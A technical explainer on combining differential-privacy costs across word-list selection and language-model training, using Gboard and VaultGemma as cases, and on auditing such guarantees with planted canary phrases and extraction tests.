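The test has its own ε, which adds to the total. Hu and colleagues fully work out the method only for principal component analysis, a way of simplifying numerical data, though they expect it to apply to other steps.

This helps little with a word list, because the analysis covers records that are points in space, which can move slightly, whereas a word is either on the list or replaced by a placeholder. The practical choices for a vocabulary are to take it from a public source or to select it privately and count that selection toward the total privacy loss.

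### One training run with three word lists

Suppose a company trains a next-word model with a user-level guarantee of ε = 5.37 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and publishes both the model and its word list. The total privacy loss of both releases depends on where the list came from.

| Source of the word list | Cost of the list | Guarantee for list and model together |
|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary | None | ε = 5.37, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
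| Private selection from the same users | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | ε = 6.37, δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Raw counts from the same users | No finite ε unless δ = 1 | None worth stating |

The public list is free by the test above.

For the privately selected list, the costs add. Leaving out δ, the probability that the pipeline produces a particular list ℓ and then a model in some set S is a product:

Pr[ℓ from D] · Pr[model in S, given ℓ and D].

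Removing one user multiplies or divides the first factor by at most e¹ and the second by at most e^5.37, so the product changes by a factor of at most e^6.37. The second bound relies on the test for free steps. Once the list ℓ is fixed, mapping each person's text to it doesn't depend on anyone else's text, so training has the same guarantee for every possible ℓ.

A word list built from raw counts has no meaningful DP guarantee, even with a minimum number of users per word, and releasing a well-protected model alongside it can't help. If the list and model together had such a guarantee, throwing away the model would leave a list with the same guarantee. The noise in training still limits what the model reveals beyond the list, so this pipeline is better than one with no DP. But the company can't truthfully state ε = 5.37 for everything it published.

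Keeping the vocabulary secret is not a reliable fix. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary from the model's answers alone. They filled its limited input window with a repeated string and tested whether a fact placed before the string still affected the answers, which showed how many tokens the string used. Recovering the whole vocabulary took 820 million queries, but checking a few suspected strings takes far fewer.

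Experiments with synthetic tables show that a carelessly built list can reveal whose records are in the private data. A program that generates artificial records needs the possible values of each column, and some popular software reads them straight from that data. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) reports that a membership attack succeeded almost perfectly in this case, whichever DP generator was used. The leak came mainly from the smallest and largest values of numerical columns, which can belong to a single individual, like a word that only one person types. According to *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), extracting the values with DP reduced common attacks to random guessing, even for the most exposed records, but made the synthetic data 2.5–8% less useful on average.

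Manzonelli and colleagues found the same omission in earlier work on private topic models, which had mostly treated the vocabulary as public, although in practice it comes from the training documents.

### A tighter sum

Adding the ε values is always valid, but 6.37 overstates the privacy loss from the list. If both stages use Gaussian noise, the company can add their ρ values instead and convert the total to ε.

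The training run has ρ = 0.35, and noisy word counts with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ have ρ ≈ 0.0145. The total is 0.3645, or ε ≈ 5.5 under the exact conversion, compared with 5.4 for training alone. Allowing another 10⁻¹⁰ for words that only one person submitted brings δ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The private list raises ε by about 0.1, not 1, because ρ grows roughly with the square of ε when ε is small. A stage with a fifth of the ε therefore has far less than a fifth of the ρ.

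Not every stage uses Gaussian noise. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, developed accounting for pipelines that mix several kinds of mechanism, including private selection of a list. The most precise method describes each stage by its privacy loss distribution, which records how strongly each possible output would point to one dataset over its neighbour, and how likely that output is. Software combines the distributions of all stages and reads off the final ε. The difficulty is that an engineer can no longer simply assign ε = 1 to one stage and the rest to another. Their procedure, MixCal, solves this by trial:

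1. Choose what share each stage should get, such as 10% for preparation and 90% for the main stage.
2. Guess a total in terms of ρ, which does add up, and set each stage's noise from its share.
3. Compute the exact ε of the combination.
4. Raise the guess if the exact ε is below the target, lower it if it is above, and repeat.

In a pipeline that generates a private table and then fine-tunes a language model, the tighter accounting lowered the noise multiplier for fine-tuning from 2.34 to 2.18 at ε = 1. This modest gain requires no change to the data or the model. Ganev and colleagues used the 10/90 split in their experiments but have no method for finding the best split.

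The most precise method is valid in general only if the company fixes each stage's privacy settings in advance. If engineers choose the amount of training noise after seeing the finished word list, they should add up ρ instead, because that sum remains valid when later settings depend on earlier results.

### Using different people for each stage

The privacy losses don't add if one group of users supplies the word list and a separate group supplies the training text. Removing someone from the list group can change the list, which is protected at ε = 1. The model is then computed from the list and other people's text, so it reveals nothing more about that person. Removing someone from the training group leaves the list unchanged and affects only the model, which is trained at ε = 5.37. Each user's data enters only one of the two steps, so the guarantee for all users is the larger figure,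 ε = 5.37 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The assignment to groups must also pass the test for steps that add no privacy loss. A fixed function of the account number passes, but sorting the users and cutting the list in half fails because removing one user can move another into the other group. Someone with an account in each group incurs the privacy loss from both.

Gboard's word discovery applies this rule to its two passes. Each pass uses new phones, so *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* reports the same guarantee for both passes together as for one. The rule probably doesn't apply to discovery and model training combined. Discovery for American English used 15 million phones, and Xu and colleagues estimated that 13 to 15 million were available for training. Training the 2023 American English model took at least 8.8 million participations, with at most two per phone,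 so it used at least 4.4 million phones. The discovery and training counts may not cover the same phones, but a large overlap is hard to avoid.

### Matching the units before adding

Word discovery has ε = 0.315 and the American English model has ε = 4.49, both at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Adding them to get about 4.8 is meaningless because the first guarantee applies to one word and the second to everything on a phone.

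The company must convert both privacy costs to the same unit before adding them. A phone with fewer than 60 words to contribute fills the remaining places with dummy entries, so replacing all 60 with dummies amounts to removing the phone's contribution. The crude bound of ε = 18.9 for 60 words therefore applies to the whole phone, and adding training brings the total to ε = 23.4. With a δ of about 0.04, that total is not a useful guarantee.

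The alternative is to protect one word in both stages, which also requires matching definitions of neighbouring datasets. Gboard's training guarantee compares a phone's real updates with updates of zero, while the discovery guarantee compares one word with another. Changing a word can reverse the direction of an update of length C, a difference of 2C. This quadruples ρ from 0.25 to 1, which gives ε ≈ 9.6. Adding 0.315 for discovery yields about 9.9 for a single word, with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee is valid but much weaker than the 4.8 obtained by adding the original ε values without this adjustment, and it does not cover a secret that someone typed in several messages.

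### What the published figures leave out

Xu and colleagues say that each of Gboard's privacy guarantees covers a single training run and excludes the tuning of settings, the choice of the final model version, and live tests on users.

They tuned the learning rate and clipping bound in smaller runs, with 500 phones per round. A comparison run of that size had a noise multiplier of 0.54. If the tuning runs used the same noise, the privacy loss for a phone that joined one round of a 1,000-round run would have been up to ρ ≈ 17, about fifty times the loss in the final Spanish run. This bound covers everything the run produced, including the intermediate models sent to other phones. Most people would see only the final model, which the tuning runs affected only through the two chosen settings. Those settings probably reveal very little about any phone's data, but the published ε doesn't prove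 that. Tuning on public text would avoid this privacy loss.

Each guarantee also covers only one model. In 2023 Google trained both a next-word model and a re-ranking model for Spanish in Spain, with ρ = 0.35 and ρ = 0.89. The timer that spaces out a phone's contributions runs separately for each model, so the same phone could help train both. A phone that did would have a total of ρ = 1.24, or ε ≈ 10.9, compared with the published ε values of 5.37 and 9.01 for the individual models. Retraining a model on the same people's text adds to the total, so a guarantee for a person's whole history with the keyboard would have to include every training run.

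Defining the privacy guarantee per device has a similar effect. If someone's phone and tablet both contribute as much as the limits allow, that person's ρ rises from 0.35 to 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, and ε rises from 5.37 to about 11.6.

### VaultGemma and the sequence as a unit

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a privacy guarantee can depend on the unit it protects, even when ε is low. It describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP from the start, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Most private training of large models covers only fine-tuning, which does not protect secrets the model has already memorised. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, with a noise multiplier of 0.61, and used the same sampling method as the privacy accounting.

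The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after the pipeline samples documents and packs them together. A long document may span several units, and the pipeline could also sample a document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For a short document with seven copies in seven sequences, the general group rule gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. A calculation designed for groups would give a tighter bound, but someone who wrote hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee for all of them together.

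The δ is also high for a dataset with so many units. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so if the final mixture was about that size, δ is slightly above 1/n, when it should be far below. A δ that large permits a mechanism that publishes a random sequence in full, though Gaussian noise doesn't fail that way in practice. The same run also satisfies a smaller δ with a larger ε, and it would be useful to know that second pair.

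VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer as Google's earlier Gemma models, with about 256,000 entries, and Sinha and colleagues call it non-private. If the tokenizer's training text overlapped with VaultGemma's, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer and model as a whole. Google had already published the tokenizer, so releasing VaultGemma revealed nothing new through it. The guarantee of ε = 2 is best read as a limit on what the model reveals beyond what the tokenizer had already disclosed.

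To choose the final settings, the team trained many smaller models, trying seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level, and five training lengths. They did not report a privacy cost for these runs.

The protection seems to work well in practice. The team gave VaultGemma 50-token passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued them correctly. They detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies, while every Gemma model trained without DP showed some. The protection also reduced accuracy. VaultGemma scored 52% on a test of easy science questions, about the same as the largest GPT-2 model from 2019, while Gemma 3 of the same size scored 71%.

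### A checklist for reporting

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It arranges the factors that matter in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common hazards in putting the mathematics into practice. The guidance is meant to help organisations assess claims that a value of ε can't settle by itself. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

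A report on a pipeline that combines DP with a fixed vocabulary and contribution limits should answer the following questions. Several follow Xu and colleagues' published account of Gboard.

1. *Guarantee.* What are ε and δ, and how does δ compare with 1/n? If the accounting used ρ, what is it? Readers need ρ to add up several releases.
2. *Unit.* Does the guarantee protect a word, a sequence, a device or a person? How many units can one person have?
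3. *Neighbouring datasets.* Does the definition remove a unit, replace it with another, or set its contribution to zero?
4. *Outputs.* Does the guarantee cover only the final model, or also the word list and the intermediate versions? Gboard's covers every intermediate model, including those sent to phones.
5. *Vocabulary.* Where did the list or tokenizer come from? If it came from users, what did it cost, and in which unit? Can its entries be combined to spell words that aren't on it?
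6. *Other preparation.* Which steps compare or combine different users' text? How did the company choose k, and did it apply the cap before or after packing?
7. *Participation.* How often could one user take part, and how far apart? Did the company enforce these limits or only measure them afterwards? If the proof relies on random sampling, did the software really sample that way?
8. *Combination.* Did the company add the costs of different stages or take the largest? If it took the largest, what kept the groups of users separate?
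9. *Exclusions.* Which tuning runs, live tests, earlier versions and other models used the same people's text without entering the total?
10. *Later processing.* What did the company do to the output after adding noise, and did any of it go back to the private data? *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) recommends disclosing such changes even when they cost no privacy, because they affect how far users can rely on the results.
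11. *Trust.* Who could see the text or the updates before the noise went in, and can outsiders inspect the code? Gboard's 2023 guarantee assumes that Google runs the mechanism correctly, and Google has published the core of the code.

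## Testing the combined protections with planted phrases

A published ε depends on the software doing what the proof describes. If an engineer mistakenly sets the noise too low, or some phones don't follow their timers, the published ε won't reflect the error.

Such mistakes are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They sort most bugs into four types: private data leaks into code that shouldn't depend on it, the program underestimates how far one person can move a result, it adds the wrong amount of noise, or the component that adds the noise is faulty. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record and replays the same random outputs in both runs. If anything outside the protected steps differs, private data has leaked. The tool also measures how far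 the inputs to each noise step moved and compares this with the limit set in the code.

A test of this kind locates a bug, but it doesn't cover a live system with millions of phones. The alternative is to plant artificial secrets in the training data and try to extract them from the finished model. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for Gboard because it tests the complete software under real conditions, including cases where the theory's assumptions don't hold.

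### Rank and extraction

The method comes from *The Secret Sharer*, and a planted phrase is known as a canary:

1. *Choose a format.* Part of the phrase is fixed and part is random, such as "the random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. *Plant it.* Draw the random part once and insert the phrase into the training data a chosen number of times.
3. *Train.* Use exactly the same settings as for the real model.
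4. *Compare.* Check how likely the model finds the planted phrase compared with other phrases that the same draw could have produced.

The comparison is fair because the planted phrase is drawn at random, so a model that was not trained on it would favour it only by chance. Sorting all the candidates from most to least likely gives the phrase's rank. In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

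Exposure expresses the same result on a logarithmic scale. If R is the set of candidates,

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

Each additional unit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. With a billion candidates, the maximum exposure is about 30, and a phrase the model hasn't memorised has a median exposure of 1. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this measure because comparing likelihoods reveals slight memorisation that doesn't show in the text a model generates.

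Extraction is a stricter test. The attacker knows only the beginning of the phrase and has to find the rest. Trying every possible ending is often impractical, so the Gboard test used beam search, which extends the phrase one word at a time and keeps the five most likely versions at each step.

### The 2020 Gboard test

Ramaswamy and colleagues added 189 synthetic devices to the live training of their Spanish model. They made 27 phrases, each of five words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, such as *extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos* ("foreign concerts marketing spoonfuls seconds"). They put each phrase on 1, 4 or 16 devices, with 1, 14 or 200 copies per device, and used three phrases for each of the nine combinations. Every device held 200 sentences, with public text making up the rest where there were fewer than 200 copies.

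After 2,000 rounds, the team gave the model the first two words of each phrase. They ranked the true three-word ending among about two million random ones and used beam search to see whether the phrase was among the five most likely continuations.

| Devices with the phrase | Copies per device | Expected times seen in training | Ranks of the three phrases | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 0 of 3 |
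| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

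The number of devices mattered more than the number of copies. The team couldn't extract any of the phrases that appeared 920,000 times in training from four devices, but they extracted all three that appeared 257,600 times from sixteen devices. Clipping would produce this pattern, because a device with 200 copies of a phrase can't move the model any further than a device with 14.

Some of the phrases that were not extracted still showed signs of memorisation. Without any memorisation, a phrase's rank would be random, and its chance of placing 1,600th or better among two million would be one in 1,250. The chance that at least one of nine phrases would do so is under 1%, so the model had probably learned a little about that single-device phrase. All three phrases planted on sixteen devices with one copy each ranked in the top 7%, which would happen by chance about once in 3,700 tries.

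Nine single-device phrases are also a small sample. Even if an attacker could extract 28% of such phrases, there would be a 5% chance that none of the nine would be extracted. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would allow stronger conclusions, but one run took three weeks on users' phones.

### Which measures the test examined

The fixed vocabulary played no part in these results, because every planted word was on the list.

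The test also did not examine how spacing out a device's contributions helps, because the synthetic devices were always available and exempt from pace steering. Each joined about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, compared with about ten for an average phone. With a noise multiplier of 0.8, and without counting any privacy gained from random selection, this gives ρ ≈ 898, or ε ≈ 1,200. The formal guarantee for these devices was therefore meaningless, which makes it more impressive that no phrase planted on a single device could be extracted.

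The paper doesn't state the example cap used in production. The expected counts in the table equal 1,150 times the number of copies, which would be right only if each device trained on all 200 of its sentences in every round it joined. Any cap was therefore either at least 200 sentences or left out of the calculation.

That leaves clipping, noise and the averaging of 20,000 updates per round. The team didn't run the test without clipping or without noise, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

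The noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. If all of a device's updates had pointed the same way, they would have moved the model by up to 1,150 × C/n. That would have stood out clearly from the noise, which over 2,000 rounds has a standard deviation of √2,000 × 0.8 × C/n ≈ 36 × C/n in any one direction. The updates probably varied in direction, and ordinary Spanish text from thousands of other phones pulled the model away from the planted phrases.

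*The Secret Sharer* also found that DP training can protect data better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. A small model trained without DP memorised a single planted number with an exposure of 31. Clipping and a very small amount of noise reduced the exposure to 2.8, even though an ε of 10⁹ gives no meaningful guarantee. Three standard ways to prevent overfitting, namely weight decay, dropout and storing the parameters less precisely, did not stop extraction.

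### Secrets shared by several people

If sixteen people share an alarm password and one of them leaves the dataset, the password still appears in the other fifteen people's data. A model could memorise the password and still satisfy user-level DP, because removing any one person's data would hardly change the model's behaviour.

For sixteen users, group privacy weakens a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) to ε = 16, with a δ that is far too high. If the guarantee comes from Gaussian noise, δ can stay at 10⁻⁸, but ε then rises to about 22. Neither guarantee gives useful protection, since even e¹⁶ is almost nine million.

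Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that learning phrases used by enough people can be necessary for accuracy and for serving smaller groups of users fairly. A keyboard that learned nothing from a few thousand speakers of a dialect would serve them badly. However, training treats a regional greeting and a door code the same way if the same number of people type them equally often.

Differential privacy doesn't set a number of users above which a model may learn a phrase, because its protection weakens gradually as the group sharing the phrase grows. The company has to choose that number, then plant phrases in groups smaller and larger than it. If the model should learn slang used by 5,000 people but not a code shared by 50 employees, the test needs groups of both sizes.

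The sixteen test devices behind the 2020 result joined training about 18,400 times in total, as often as 1,840 average phones, so the result doesn't put the cut-off at sixteen ordinary phones. If the number of participations determines whether the model learns a phrase, which the test didn't check, roughly 1,840 people would have to type a phrase before the model learned it.

### Separating grouping, clipping and noise

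*Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the comparisons that the live test lacked. The researchers simulated federated training of the same type of model as in the live test, using Stack Overflow posts by 392,000 users. They planted 90 phrases, each shared by about 8, 24 or 78 users on average, and replaced 1%, 10% or all of those users' posts with the phrase.

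In half of the comparisons, each simulated device held one person's posts. In the other half, the researchers shuffled all the posts and distributed them among artificial users. The table shows results after 8,000 rounds with 5,000 users each. A phrase "ranked first" if its ending ranked above two million random ones. Beam search started from the phrase's first word.

| Posts | Training | Ranked first (of 90) | Extracted (of 90) | Words predicted correctly |
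|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | No clipping or noise | 65 | 58 | 24.6% |
| Shuffled | Clipping | 58 | 49 | 24.2% |
| Shuffled | Clipping and noise | 48 | 42 | 23.9% |
| Grouped by user | No clipping or noise | 26 | 2 | 24.5% |
| Grouped by user | Clipping | 11 | 0 | 24.0% |
| Grouped by user | Clipping and noise | 12 | 0 | 23.3% |

Grouping the posts by user had the largest effect, although it isn't usually considered a privacy measure. It reduced the number of extracted phrases from 58 to 2 before any clipping. Thakkar and colleagues suspect this is because grouping concentrates the copies of each phrase on a few devices. Once a device's local model has learned the phrase, further copies probably add little to its update.

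The shuffled rows show what can happen when a pipeline attributes text to the wrong person. Both models with noise had the same guarantee, ε = 18.8 at δ = 10⁻⁷, but in the shuffled version it protected artificial users, each with a random bundle of posts. A real person's repeated phrase was spread over many bundles, and the researchers could still extract 42 of the 90 phrases.

With grouped posts, clipping reduced the number of phrases that ranked first from 26 to 11, and adding noise did not reduce it further. Noise is still necessary for a finite ε, and this attack may have been too weak to reveal its effect.

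The study also offers indirect evidence about the effect of users participating less often. With no clipping or noise, none of the 90 phrases ranked first after about ten passes through the grouped data instead of 100. But the model was also less accurate, at 23.3%, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

These results come from a model with 1.3 million parameters. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained by federated learning memorise their clients' data, so grouping alone is not a sufficient defence.

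### Newer ways to audit a model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) sets three goals for an audit. The audit should need only one or two training runs, work by observing outputs without changing the algorithm, and never underestimate the true privacy loss. The 2020 test largely met the first two goals but didn't estimate ε.

In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) estimate ε from a single run. They fix the problem with participation by having test devices join training exactly as real ones do. Each test device has its own random update, scaled to the clipping bound, and sends that same update every time it takes part, rather than learning from planted text. After training, the auditor measures how closely the final model's parameters align with each of these updates. In a model with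 millions of parameters, a random update that wasn't used in training would be almost perpendicular to the final parameters, so even a slight alignment is detectable.

The test of the combined protections used Stack Overflow posts, with 1,000 test devices among 341,000 real users, each joining one round. The test devices lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

| Noise multiplier | Formal ε | Estimated ε, final model only | Estimated ε, all rounds visible |
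|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | ∞ | 4.60 | 45,800 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 1.97 | 382 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 1.18 | 89.4 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 0.57 | 2.69 |

These estimates show a clear benefit from noise, which the extraction test by Thakkar and colleagues did not detect. The estimates also rose sharply when each test device joined two, four or eight rounds, which is direct evidence that participation limits help. They describe one attack and are not upper bounds on what an attacker could learn. The method also bypasses the text, so it can't test a word list or an example cap.

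Whether an audit finds anything can depend on the planted text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write artificial e-mails, using settings that made its word choices unusual. They planted one copy of each while fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on the Enron e-mails, with clipping and a tiny amount of noise. An attacker could detect some of these e-mails at a rate the researchers consider worrying, identifying at least 75% of the planted ones while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. Random tokens, real e-mails and invented personal details all stayed below this level, so an auditor who planted only those would have wrongly approved the model.

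Gboard's phrases of random words may have been harder to memorise than real secrets. Mitchell and colleagues found that random text is especially hard to learn when fine-tuning can change only a small part of the model, though fully fine-tuned models memorised it easily after ten copies. They say an audit that finds no memorisation is necessary but often insufficient.

Random text can also be the better choice for planted phrases. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a system in which users vote for artificial texts that resemble their own. The system caps each user's records, clips their votes and adds noise, with a formal ε of 1.695. Attacks demonstrated an ε of at most 0.68 with real users' text and up to 1.11 with random strings. A word list would replace most such strings with the placeholder, so an auditor of a word-level model can't rely on them.

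A weak audit can miss a serious bug. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited an image classifier with a formal ε of 8 in a single run. They demonstrated an ε of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. If a bug had raised the true ε to 16 and each method still recovered the same share of it, the weakest method would give 6.6, which would look consistent with the claimed 8, but the new one would give 13.4 and reveal the bug. The new method also extends to DP-FTRL, but the auditor must see the noisy update from every step.

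### A test that separates the measures

A test has to switch each protection on and off independently to separate their effects. It should use public posts, because training on users' real messages without protection would put the writers' privacy at risk.

An engineer can test the fixed vocabulary without training a model, by running two copies of a message through the pipeline, each with a different password that isn't in the vocabulary. The mapping has failed if the mapped texts differ. If they are identical, no attack on the model can reveal which of the two passwords the message contained.

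Testing the other measures requires planted phrases made of words in the fixed vocabulary. Suppose a simulated run has 2,000 rounds, and each test user has 5,000 messages, 100 of which contain a phrase unique to that user. A cap of 50 messages per user, chosen at random before training, leaves one copy of the phrase on average. A participation limit reduces the number of rounds each test user joins from 1,000 to three.

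The cap and the participation limit apply to individual test users, so one run can include all four combinations. Clipping and noise affect everyone, so the test needs three runs. The predictions below assume training on phones, where clipping applies to a user's whole update.

| Cap | Participation limit | Times seen | No clipping or noise | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
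| Off | Off | 100,000 | High ranks, some extracted | Some high ranks, few or none extracted | Mostly random ranks |
| On | Off | 1,000 | Lower ranks than without a cap | About the same as without a cap | About the same as without a cap |
| Off | On | 300 | Slightly better than random | Close to random | Random |
| On | On | 3 | Random | Random | Random |

The prediction for the cap is the least certain. The cap should help when updates aren't clipped, because a user with 5,000 messages can then send a much larger update than one with 50, but it probably adds little once they are clipped, for the reasons given in the discussion of caps. If the cap still made a clear difference with clipping, it would be protecting users in a way that clipping doesn't.

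In data-centre training that clips each example separately, the cap should make a difference in all three runs, because each copy of the phrase has its own clipped gradient.

The engineer can test the vocabulary in the same experiment by repeating all twelve cells with passwords as the planted secrets. If the passwords aren't in the vocabulary, the model can't produce them in any cell. Once the engineer adds them, the results should resemble those in the table.

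Beam search alone would miss most of these differences, so the test should also record ranks and, for clipping, noise and participation, an estimate of ε. The test needs some phrases that many users share, to confirm that the attack can succeed, as the six phrases from sixteen devices did in 2020. It also needs phrases that nobody planted, to show what random ranks look like.

Each cell should have about 100 phrases. If the attack then extracts none, the true extraction rate is probably below 3%, whereas with three phrases it could be as high as 63%. But *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) warns that canaries planted in the same run can interfere with each other and weaken the audit, so spreading them over several runs is safer.

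The company can then plant a few phrases in the production run, on test devices that obey the timer and the cap like any other phone. If the model learns those phrases better than it did in the simulation with every protection on, the company should look for a bug or a violated assumption before releasing the model.
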